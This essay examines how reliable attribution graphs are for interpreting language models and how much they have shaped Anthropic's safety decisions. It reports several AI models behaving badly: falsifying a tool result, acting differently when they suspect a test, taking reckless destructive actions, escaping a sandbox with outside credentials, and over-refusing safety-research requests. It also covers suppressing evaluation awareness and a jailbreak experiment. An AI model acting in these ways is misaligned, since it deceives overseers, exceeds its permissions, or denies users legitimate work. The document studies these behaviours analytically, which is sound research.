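The design that lets a CLT skip a step also gives its graphs shorter paths, such as 2.3 steps rather than 3.7 on the Copenhagen prompt. In the per-layer graph for that prompt, several of the repeated Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

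Real models may repeat themselves in this way, because in many of them the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so information written early becomes relatively faint unless later layers write it again. Merging seven repetitions of "Copenhagen" into one feature loses little useful information, but merging away the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark loses part of how the model built up its answer.

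Per-layer graphs have their own weakness. If the transcoder misses one feature in a long chain, a researcher can't trace the chain any further back. For an important prompt, it would be sensible to make both kinds of graph and intervene where they disagree.

### A mechanism known in advance

Researchers can also apply the method to a mechanism that others have already worked out. The AI interpretability company Goodfire did this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using incomplete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible completion is a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that certain neurons in the model suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

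Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with about 590,000 features, a graph for the 1711 sentence, and the most influential features in that graph. The researchers then changed the starting year through the whole century and recorded which endings each feature promoted. Many of the features were clearly relevant. Some were most active just before the larger number in a sequence, in one case a date in Roman numerals. But they didn't divide up the work as the neurons did:

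| Feature | Starting years with an effect | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | almost any | mainly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | low numbers |

Feature 425104 was the strongest input to one of the likely endings, but it hardly responds to the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after a start in 1790. Feature 349410 seems to work more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. Feature 402486 ranked 14th of 137 features by influence, but it pushes in the wrong direction. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active in phrases like "pros and cons".

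Goodfire reasonably takes the replication as support for the method, since the CLT found relevant structure without the laborious experiments needed for the original discovery. But the match is only partial. If the neuron account is right, someone who had only the graph would have found features about larger numbers but missed the comparison that GPT-2 makes.

A sparsity penalty that favours lookup tables would be expected to produce narrow features like these, but there are other explanations. The researchers selected the features using one prompt and measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, while the model may use many features together to make the comparison. They also hand-picked the features to display. Intervening on the features would help distinguish these explanations.

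### Would the method find something in a random network?

Plausible feature labels can still be wrong, so it helps to know how often a method produces plausible explanations when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where a simple classifier trained on the model's activity predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

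The paper cites studies that found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in randomly initialised transformers, and others that found circuits in random networks. None of its examples are attribution graphs, but the concern still applies to them because the transcoders used to build them are trained in much the same way as sparse autoencoders.

A related problem is that several explanations can fit the same trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, they found more than one that met the field's usual standards. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and different algorithms passed the same causal tests. The result of an intervention may therefore fit both a graph and a competing graph, unless the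 researcher chooses an intervention for which the two predict different results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a version of the network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and reporting how the real result compares. Twenty random versions can be enough for a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ versions is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 when $B = 20$.

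For attribution graphs, a full control of this kind would mean training transcoders on a random network and giving its graphs to readers who don't know which network they came from. That would take a lot of resources for a model the size of Haiku. A less demanding control is to intervene on random or merely related features at the same strength. The general "bomb" features in the Haiku jailbreak experiment were controls of this kind, as were the random features that Hanna and Ameisen raised in Qwen-3. Such controls show that a particular set of features matters, but not that the whole graph is right.

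### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, mostly about short pieces of mechanism, and don't claim that the graphs are faithful in general. On this view, poor faithfulness many layers downstream makes a graph a less efficient source of hypotheses, but it doesn't undermine a claim that has passed its own test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is compatible with this view because its statistical requirements don't apply to exploratory work that generates hypotheses.

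This defence depends on the quality of the tests, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as "very coarse" because they usually perturb whole groups of features and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. They also typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. The graphs' predictions are much finer, covering the effect of any one feature at any layer on any other.

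The tests still matter, because interventions on Haiku's "unknown name" and "new sentence" features both gave results that the graphs didn't predict. Researchers happened to check those two claims, but a typical graph has thousands of edges that nobody has checked.

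## How much depended on choices made by hand?

A computer calculates every edge in an attribution graph, but people choose the prompt, name the features and decide what the published diagram shows. If those choices shaped the result, a diagram could mostly reflect what the researchers expected to find.

### One diagram from start to finish

Ameisen and colleagues document these choices most fully for a prompt they gave their 18-layer research model, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completes the acronym with "DAG".

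The researchers made up the organisation's name, so the model had to build the acronym instead of recalling it. They also supplied the "N", which left three letters that form a single token in the model's vocabulary. Since a graph explains one next token, one graph could cover the rest of the acronym. For another invented name, the International Advanced Security Group, they supplied "IA" and traced "SG".

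In a longer reply, researchers also have to choose which word to trace. Lindsey and colleagues traced "I" as a stand-in for Haiku's decision to refuse. In the acrostic jailbreak, they got quite different accounts from the graphs for "BOMB" and "However".

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the acronym graph using thresholds they had set by hand, then labelled the features. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

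The researchers then merged features into supernodes. They might group features that are active on similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on which aspect matters for their claim, so the claim helps determine the groups that illustrate it. This seems harmless for the three "Digital" features, which all matter only because the word begins with D. But in a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode combines features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and a feature that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers keep a feature like this if one of its meanings fits the prompt. That rule is reasonable, but readers couldn't guess it from the supernode's label.

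The arrows between boxes also depend on the grouping. The strength of the arrow from group $S$ to group $T$ is

$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} w_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} w_t}$$

where $A'_{ts}$ is the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $w_t$ gives more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their own group. Suppose $T$ contains two equally weighted features that receive 0.6 and 0.2 from $S$. The arrow then has a strength of 0.4. If a researcher leaves the second feature out of the box, the strength rises to 0.6, though nothing in the model has changed.

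The researchers next choose which parts of the graph to draw. The published diagram has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" has little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it matters mainly through attention, which the graph doesn't explain. They also leave out parts they call "boring", such as maths-detecting features in an addition graph. Which parts are boring depends on the question, since someone studying why a model treats a prompt as maths would need those features.

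For the Haiku graphs, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged some nodes of interest by hand so that pruning would keep them. This makes the interactive graphs easier to explore, but a node may appear in a published graph because someone tagged it, not because it was influential enough to survive pruning.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by reversing each group's activity, using the range of layers that most reduced the score for "DAG" for that group. Reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect, partly because it contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six. The "say _A" group had an effect when reversed at five times that strength. A group's apparent importance in such a test therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers put in it.

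The main safeguard is the order of the work. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't rename a group to match a surprising result. They also tried to pick their case studies before running the tests. But they adjusted the layers and strengths of the interventions by looking at the effects, so the safeguard doesn't cover those choices.

### How often are the labels wrong?

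Researchers can check feature labels thoroughly on two-digit addition, because there are only 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran all of them through Haiku and plotted which ones activated each feature. Each plot fully describes the feature's activity on this task, so they could compare it with the label they had given the feature after reading snippets of ordinary text.

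The researchers had made numerous mistakes in interpreting features. For example, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they thought it meant "the sum ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it in the text snippets. A feature with that meaning would also be active on 12 + 13. They also struggled to distinguish features that track the rough size of a number at different scales, and to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or only seemed to because those inputs were common in the text.

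Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active in a table of astronomical observations and in a citation to the journal *Polymer*. In the table, a measurement had started at minute 6 and would probably last about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. The citation was to volume 36, and the feature helps add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. Someone who read only the snippets might have labelled the feature "tables and references".

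Nobody can list every possible harmful request and plot a refusal feature against all of them. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse for refusal features, with dozens of slightly different ones to tell apart. They suspect that labels like "harmful request" and "unknown entity" lump together features with more specialised roles at different depths in the model.

The mistake about sums ending in 5 could also be made with refusals. A feature that is active just before an apology could represent the harm the model has detected or the apology it's about to write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some of the "refusal directions" in earlier research may really represent harm. An intervention can help distinguish the two, as it did when Haiku wrote a safety notice about bleach instead of refusing. But this tests a whole group of features at once, so some of them could still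 be mislabeled.

### Why the researchers group features at all

Researchers need supernodes because a single concept can be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a very simple concept by writing twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". A single "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found only features that were active on some of them.

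In feature splitting, the transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features, perhaps one for each kind of sentence in which "during" might come next. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of what a general one would cover. The general feature might then represent American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

Larger transcoders make the splitting worse. Their features were less general, even though they scored better on automatic measures of interpretability. The 30-million-feature transcoder behind the Haiku findings therefore probably needs more grouping by hand than a smaller one would, though a smaller one would capture less of what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues describe their manual grouping as laborious and likely to lose information, and they think the solution is a transcoder with both broad and narrow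 features.

Splitting also makes it harder to say that two prompts use the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew very similar diagrams for all three. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. The diagrams look more alike than the graphs because the same box can contain different features for different prompts. There is still good evidence for a shared mechanism, since features taken from the English prompt also changed the French and Chinese answers in the expected way.

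### Can software do the labelling and grouping?

Even a trained reader needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph, before testing anything. At that rate, reading the graphs for all 200 SORRY-Bench prompts would take 200 to 400 hours. The team instead used software to rank features by their average influence.

Ameisen and colleagues tried and rejected automatic methods for grouping features, including clustering them by what they write into the model and by how they connect in the graph.

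A more successful attempt comes from Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, who worked with cross-layer transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Their program groups the features of a graph in four steps:

1. It keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence on the output.
2. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes a few similar prompts about them, typically four or five.
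3. The program records where each feature is most active in each of these new prompts.
4. Fixed rules give each feature a role and a name, and the program merges features that share both.

The four roles are detecting one particular word, responding to a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, and promoting an upcoming word. The new prompts can correct a misleading first impression. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature is most active on "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. On the other prompts it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before the word "capital", so the program labels it "Say (capital)".

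For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A person had already annotated a Gemma graph of this prompt on Neuronpedia, choosing 21 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo scored both:

| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the program | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By a person | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The second row is useful because it scores a simplified diagram, which Ameisen and colleagues chose not to do for their own. In this diagram, only 30% of the influence on the output runs from the prompt's words through the features the person selected. The figure comes from one graph of a small model, so it isn't an estimate for Haiku, but it suggests how much a simplified diagram can leave out.

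Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by swapping answers, much as Lindsey and colleagues did when they made Haiku say "Sacramento". They suppressed the features for one item, added those for another, and checked whether the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. They let attention respond to these changes. As a control, they used random features from outside the groups, with the same number in each layer.

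| Question | Swaps tried | Success with grouped features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The grouped features clearly carry relevant information. But for each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, so the table shows the best result they found for each pair. They did a similar search with the random features, which makes the comparison fairer.

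Birardi and Paulo had only one human-labelled graph for comparing the program's groups with a person's, so they used Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source. The program's groups changed the answer to Austin in 40 cases and the person's groups did so in 38, while random features never did. A difference of two cases is too small to show that either grouping is better. The human condition also used the program's groups for the source states, because no one had annotated those graphs by hand. A selection of 21 features and one of several hundred did almost equally well, so this test can't settle which features belong in a group.

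The program also depends on human judgement. Birardi and Paulo took their four roles from earlier case studies and adjusted the thresholds on pilot graphs before fixing them for the main experiment. They haven't measured how much the results would change with slightly different thresholds. The approach has worked only on two-step factual questions, so it may not be able to sort refusal features or find a hidden goal.

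Relying on automatic scores for individual labels instead would be risky. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that these scores can be similar for a trained network and one with random weights. Birardi and Paulo cite this finding as the reason they judge their groups by whether the groups change the model's answer.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made attribution graphs for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text. They had human experts find and annotate the circuits, and argued that human-annotated circuits are still the most accurate and interpretable.

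Researchers could check that claim by having two experts annotate the same graph separately and measuring how often they agree. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure the quality of their groups and left readers to judge whether the groups make sense. Birardi and Paulo compared one person with one program, which doesn't show how much two people would differ. For the 55-node acronym graph, a simple measure would be how often the experts agree on whether two nodes belong in the same group, across all 1,485 possible pairs. It would need a correction for chance, since most pairs would be in different groups anyway.

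### What can a hand-picked example prove?

Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this rate is hard to quantify precisely. The published cases are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Even in these cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

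The one-quarter figure reflects the researchers' own sense of whether they had learned something, not the share of graphs that are correct. They also chose the prompts, so an auditor with a strange reply to explain may do better or worse.

Their medical examples show how the selection works. In the main one, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. Asked to suggest one other symptom to check for, Haiku chooses visual disturbances. The graph goes through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis represented in the graph, a bile-duct or gallbladder problem.

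After a case whose symptoms it calls "textbook", "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" briefly describes a less clear one. The prompt describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure get input from the ankles and the breathlessness, as expected, but features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, get only weak input from any of the symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku was really comparing the two diagnoses.

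The researchers call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. Choosing only successes doesn't weaken such a claim. If Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin" on one prompt, that remains true however many other prompts the researchers gave up on. But the selection matters for claims about how often Haiku reasons this way, whether it does so when the question is reworded, or whether other models do the same. An existence proof also can't show that something is absent, such as a second hidden goal.

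Selection is a problem even for existence proofs if a wrong explanation can pass the test by luck, because a researcher who tries many prompts, groups, layers and strengths will eventually get some passes. The random controls in Gemma give a rough idea of how much this risk depends on the test. Random features almost never produced a specific new answer, even after a search for the best strength. They weakened the original answer much more easily, and in three of the four sets of questions they did so more than the labelled features.

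A result like "Sacramento" is therefore hard to get by luck, but an experiment needs a control if suppressing features only makes a behaviour less common. For example, the model trained to please reward models added its extra verse less often when the researchers suppressed the bias features. Suppressing the same number of random features in the same layers would show how much of that drop was due to the bias features.

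The lack of controls also affects Lindsey and colleagues' broader argument that the method's main advantage is finding mechanisms nobody would have guessed. The planned rhymes did surprise them, but they didn't record their predictions before looking or run a blinded comparison with another method. They call their view that the graphs revealed unexpected mechanisms a "subjective answer". They already had a clear guess about the cosine problem, so that case shows that a graph can confirm a suspicion, but not that the graph would have led them to the mechanism without one.

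## Have these findings changed any safety decision?

Anthropic used attribution graphs in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026 and which is far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic describes two cases in which a graph helped explain strange behavior by the model. It does not report changing the model's training, its safeguards or the decision to release it as a result of either case.

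A method like this can affect a developer's decisions to four different degrees:

- A mention: the developer lists the method in a safety document.
- An explanation: the method helps explain a behaviour that testing had already found.
- A change in practice: the developer alters training, monitoring or safeguards because of what the method found, or makes the method part of them.
- A changed decision: the developer delays or cancels a release, or gives the model a different risk rating.

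Explaining a fault can be valuable, because a developer who misunderstands it may fix the wrong thing. But the explanation makes users safer only if somebody acts differently because of it.

### How much would a clean result be worth?

Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only "a very modest update" against danger. This matters for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) because they have to rely heavily on tests that found nothing.

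The size of the update depends on how often the method would catch a problem that was really there. Call that probability $d$, and suppose for simplicity that the method never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the odds that the model is dangerous become

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - d)$$

Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If the method would catch such a goal 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. If it would catch the goal 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

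Nobody has measured $d$ for attribution graphs, but it's probably low, since only about a quarter of prompts gave the researchers satisfying insight.

If a graph traced a harmful reply to a hidden goal, and interventions supported that explanation, this would be strong evidence of the goal even if the method usually missed such goals. Graphs are therefore better suited to investigating a suspected problem than to showing that a model is safe.

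### A tool that returned the wrong number

Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it "experimented with" attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles as practical interpretability tools. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's internal activity as input and describe its meaning in plain language.

The graphs were made slightly differently from Haiku's. They used weakly causal crosscoders, which are related to cross-layer transcoders, and followed later work by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues that explains attention. Attention turned out to be central to the more interesting case.

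Anthropic's automated audits found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool returned. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model told the user it had returned 491, the correct answer. The initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers wondered whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

The graph suggested a more benign explanation. Opus 4.6 had worked out the correct answer while reading the user's description of the program, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, two mechanisms competed. One attended to an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, and the other to an "ends in 91" feature in the user's message. The second had the stronger effect, so the model reported its own answer instead of the tool's.

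After the model wrote 491, however, features for deception and deliberate errors activated. The activation oracle described the next token as part of a subtly wrong or deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote skeptical questions about whether the output was really 491. Anthropic concludes that the model made the false report because it attended to the earlier calculation, and that it then recognised the report as misleading.

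The graph was useful here because the feature labels alone suggested deliberate deception, and a developer relying only on them might have trained against the wrong problem. The order in which features become active also matters, because a feature that becomes active after a word can't have caused it.

Still, Anthropic describes no intervention in this case. One obvious test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature in the user's message and see whether the model then reports 492. The published diagram is a schematic of one episode, so it can't show how many of the model's false reports arise this way. Even with a benign explanation, the report is false, and Anthropic still lists falsified tool results among the model's locally deceptive behaviours. Its account of the case includes no fix.

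### A model that kept writing 48

The other graph comes from Anthropic's assessment of the model's welfare, which asks whether anything in the model's processing might matter morally for its own sake. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes went back and forth between two answers in increasingly distressed language, a behavior Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² but wrote 48, and at one point it blamed a demon.

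The correct answer was 24, but the answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The graph traced the model's "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. When the activation oracle was applied to a token in the problem, its output was a description of a classic geometry question whose standard answer is 48. Both results fit the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which conflicted with its reasoning.

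The graph probably added less here than in the tool case. Anthropic says it often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect answer keys, a pattern anyone can find by checking the keys. The graph confirmed that one reply came from memory, which is useful supporting evidence but not a new finding. Anthropic doesn't say whether it corrected the keys, which would be the obvious remedy. It reports seeing no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to arise often outside training.

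Sparse autoencoder features were more useful than the graph in this investigation because researchers could run them over many transcripts. Anthropic estimates that a feature for panic and anxiety was active, in a relevant way, in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, the training sessions in which the model attempts tasks and gets scored. The feature was also active in many long chains of reasoning with no visible distress, so its activity alone doesn't show that the model is thrashing.

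### Investigations that used other tools

Anthropic didn't use attribution graphs for every unexplained behavior in the assessment. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When one user wrote that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian.

A feature for Russia became active on the word "next", before the vodka appeared, so the vodka didn't trigger it. The activation oracle also described the text as Russian at that point. Across five transcripts, where the model replied in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the oracle's descriptions kept mentioning the right language long before the reply began. So the model seems to have guessed the user's native language early and then acted on the guess. This explains what the model inferred, but not which words led to that inference or why the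 model switched languages. An attribution graph might have helped with both questions. Anthropic doesn't describe a fix here either.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude models refused reasonable requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and tried to reduce it. In its own test, the refusal rate fell from about 60% for the 4.5 models to 14% for Opus 4.6.

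Interpretability helped to explain some of the refusals that remained. In one example, a user asked for help making safety tests harder for a model to recognise as tests. Features for harmful requests and deception became active while the model read the request, so it seems to have mistaken the task for something harmful. Anthropic had worried that the model's stated reason for refusing was a cover story, but found no sign of that in the features active during the reply. The reduction in refusals is a real change in practice, but the Institute's tests prompted it.

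The new tools also have limits. Anthropic illustrated the activation oracle by applying it to Opus 4.6's activity at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", from the couplet in the Haiku work. The oracle predicted a line about a rabbit. This doesn't establish that the model had planned the line, because the activity at the line break includes information about the carrot, and the oracle is a language model that could guess the rest. Anthropic claims only that Opus 4.6 seems to treat the text as a children's rhyme about a rabbit. An oracle describes what the model's activity seems to contain, but doesn't try to show what that activity does, as a graph does.

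### Does the model know it's being tested?

The interpretability work closest to a release decision concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Outside testers have already run into this problem. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0%), but was better at picking out the test when shown a test and a real conversation (80% of the time, compared with 72%). Apollo Research found that an early version of Opus 4.6 often said it was being evaluated, and decided not to give a formal assessment because it didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

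Anthropic's response was to suppress the awareness inside the model and see what changed. Researchers built a vector $v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ in much the same way as the refusal direction, using paired prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said that the assistant was undergoing testing and the second said that it was talking with a user. They then subtracted a small amount of this vector from the model's activity $h_\ell$ as it ran:

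$$h_\ell' = h_\ell - 0.1\, c\, v_\ell$$

The constant $c$ scales all the vectors so that a strength of 1 matches the average size of the model's activity in its middle layer. The model's output became strange at strengths above roughly 0.1.

When this vector was suppressed, Opus 4.6 talked less about being tested and misbehaved moderately more in automated audits. Most of the increase came from cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it and following harmful operator instructions. Random vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests for research sabotage, framing someone for a crime and blackmail. Suppressing the vector did not significantly change the model's performance on two biology tasks, so those tests gave no sign that it was hiding its abilities.

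Anthropic gives two plausible interpretations of the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggest. Or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises a bad request, in which case it would also be suspicious of the same requests in real use. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Suppression also didn't remove all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic used the activation oracle to look for unspoken awareness in the blackmail test, and found it at a very high rate without steering and still at a fairly high rate after steering. A near-zero blackmail rate under these conditions is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

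Even so, the interpretability work supported a conclusion that Anthropic relied on in its overall assessment. Anthropic says that evaluation awareness isn't preventing it from learning about important alignment problems in Opus 4.6, citing better tests, its interpretability tools, and the model's behaviour in pilot use. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without the interpretability work.

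Before Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already used the same kind of suppression for Opus 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, it compared which features became more active during training and found a sharp increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. The same comparison for Opus 4.6 showed nothing that Anthropic found particularly concerning. These results came from steering vectors and autoencoder features, which take much less work than graphs because nobody has to read a separate diagram for each reply.

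Opus 4.7, released two months after Opus 4.6, is the clearest test of what happens when such a result looks bad. According to All Things How, a technology site, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in this model than in earlier ones. The site reports that Anthropic said the finding needed further work and hadn't fully resolved it before release. So a worrying interpretability result didn't stop the release, though releasing the model may have been reasonable, since a modest effect under artificial steering isn't proof of danger.

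### What replaced the graphs in later assessments?

Anthropic's later safety documents describe a good deal of interpretability work, mainly with tools other than attribution graphs. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, describes three of these tools. One is an activation verbaliser, which turns a model's activity at one token into text, much like the activation oracle. The technique is non-mechanistic and may make things up, but researchers treat a concept that appears consistently across tokens as solid evidence.

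Another tool was a set of emotion vectors, which researchers built from stories about characters with particular feelings. Unexpectedly, steering the model towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones reduced them. The third tool was an automated pipeline that flagged unusual transcripts from reinforcement learning for closer attention.

The pipeline changed practice by making the interpretability method part of how Anthropic monitors training. The company had already done something similar with Opus 4.6. It tracked features for evaluation awareness, deception and distress on a fraction of training transcripts, and found that one class of evaluation-awareness features was active for a genuine reason in about 1 of every 1,000 transcripts. Those cases showed which training environments made the model suspicious, including one meant to teach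 it not to go along with a user in an increasingly emotional conversation.

Features are better suited to monitoring than graphs are. Software can check whether a feature is active in thousands of transcripts and pass the unusual ones to a person or another model. Each graph explains a particular reply and needs an experienced reader.

Interpretability staff also took part in a decision before Mythos Preview was used inside the company. *Section 4a*, from the same unofficial summary, describes a new 24-hour testing period required before staff could use the model in agentic tools, which let it act on a computer. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later.

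Neither summary says that the team used attribution graphs, so the result doesn't measure how good graphs are. But it is an example of the problem with clean results, because a skilled team with access to the model's internals found no sign of the worst behaviours in a day, even though the model had them.

By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. In the model's system card, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

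It's less clear how much "aware" should mean here. Features for a rule violation could be active because the model is reading or writing about one, without influencing what it does next. In the tool case, deception features became active after the false report, so they didn't cause it. To establish what role the awareness played in Mythos 5, researchers would need interventions, or a graph that traced a destructive action back through the relevant features.

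Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5 based its claim that the model showed little misaligned behaviour on automated alignment tests. The most recent models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two configurations of a single model released in November 2026. For these, interpretability research was one of four sources of evidence on how the model might behave outside tests, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such evidence is increasingly needed because the new models more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did.

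### What the release decisions rest on

Release decisions at Anthropic follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards. For Opus 4.6, the company had to decide whether AI Safety Level 3 safeguards were enough or whether the model had reached a Level 4 threshold. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, an internal Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic says the evidence came from automated tests, expert red-teaming, outside assessments and trials that measure how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks.

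The benchmark tests were no longer hard enough to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached one threshold, the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey instead. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with the tools available then or expected soon.

Interpretability could hardly have changed this decision, because the thresholds concern what a model can do, and attribution graphs help explain why it does something. The graphs matter more to whether a model might cause harm on its own initiative, a risk Anthropic rated as low for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it found, which included subtler sabotage and overeager actions on a computer, affected the deployment assessment.

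In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company sets out its argument on this risk as eight claims. The claim to which interpretability is most relevant is that a severe, unknown misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four supports for it:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes that researchers had deliberately designed to be adversarial
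- the specific training that the models had received
- the results of the alignment assessment

Any contribution from interpretability would most naturally be part of the alignment assessment, which is one of the four supports. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It has used interpretability tools to measure this problem, but they haven't solved it.

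The clearest case of a changed risk rating is in the same document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The evidence that changed the rating was therefore the models' behaviour, and there is no indication that anyone had found warning signs beforehand by examining a model's internals.

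Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and cited the August report. The company also rated Mythos 5.2 "low". Help Net Security reports one of the behavioural results behind the recent assessments. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine the model, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Such rates can directly inform a decision because they show how often the bad behaviour happens and whether it's becoming rarer, whereas an attribution graph explains one occurrence.

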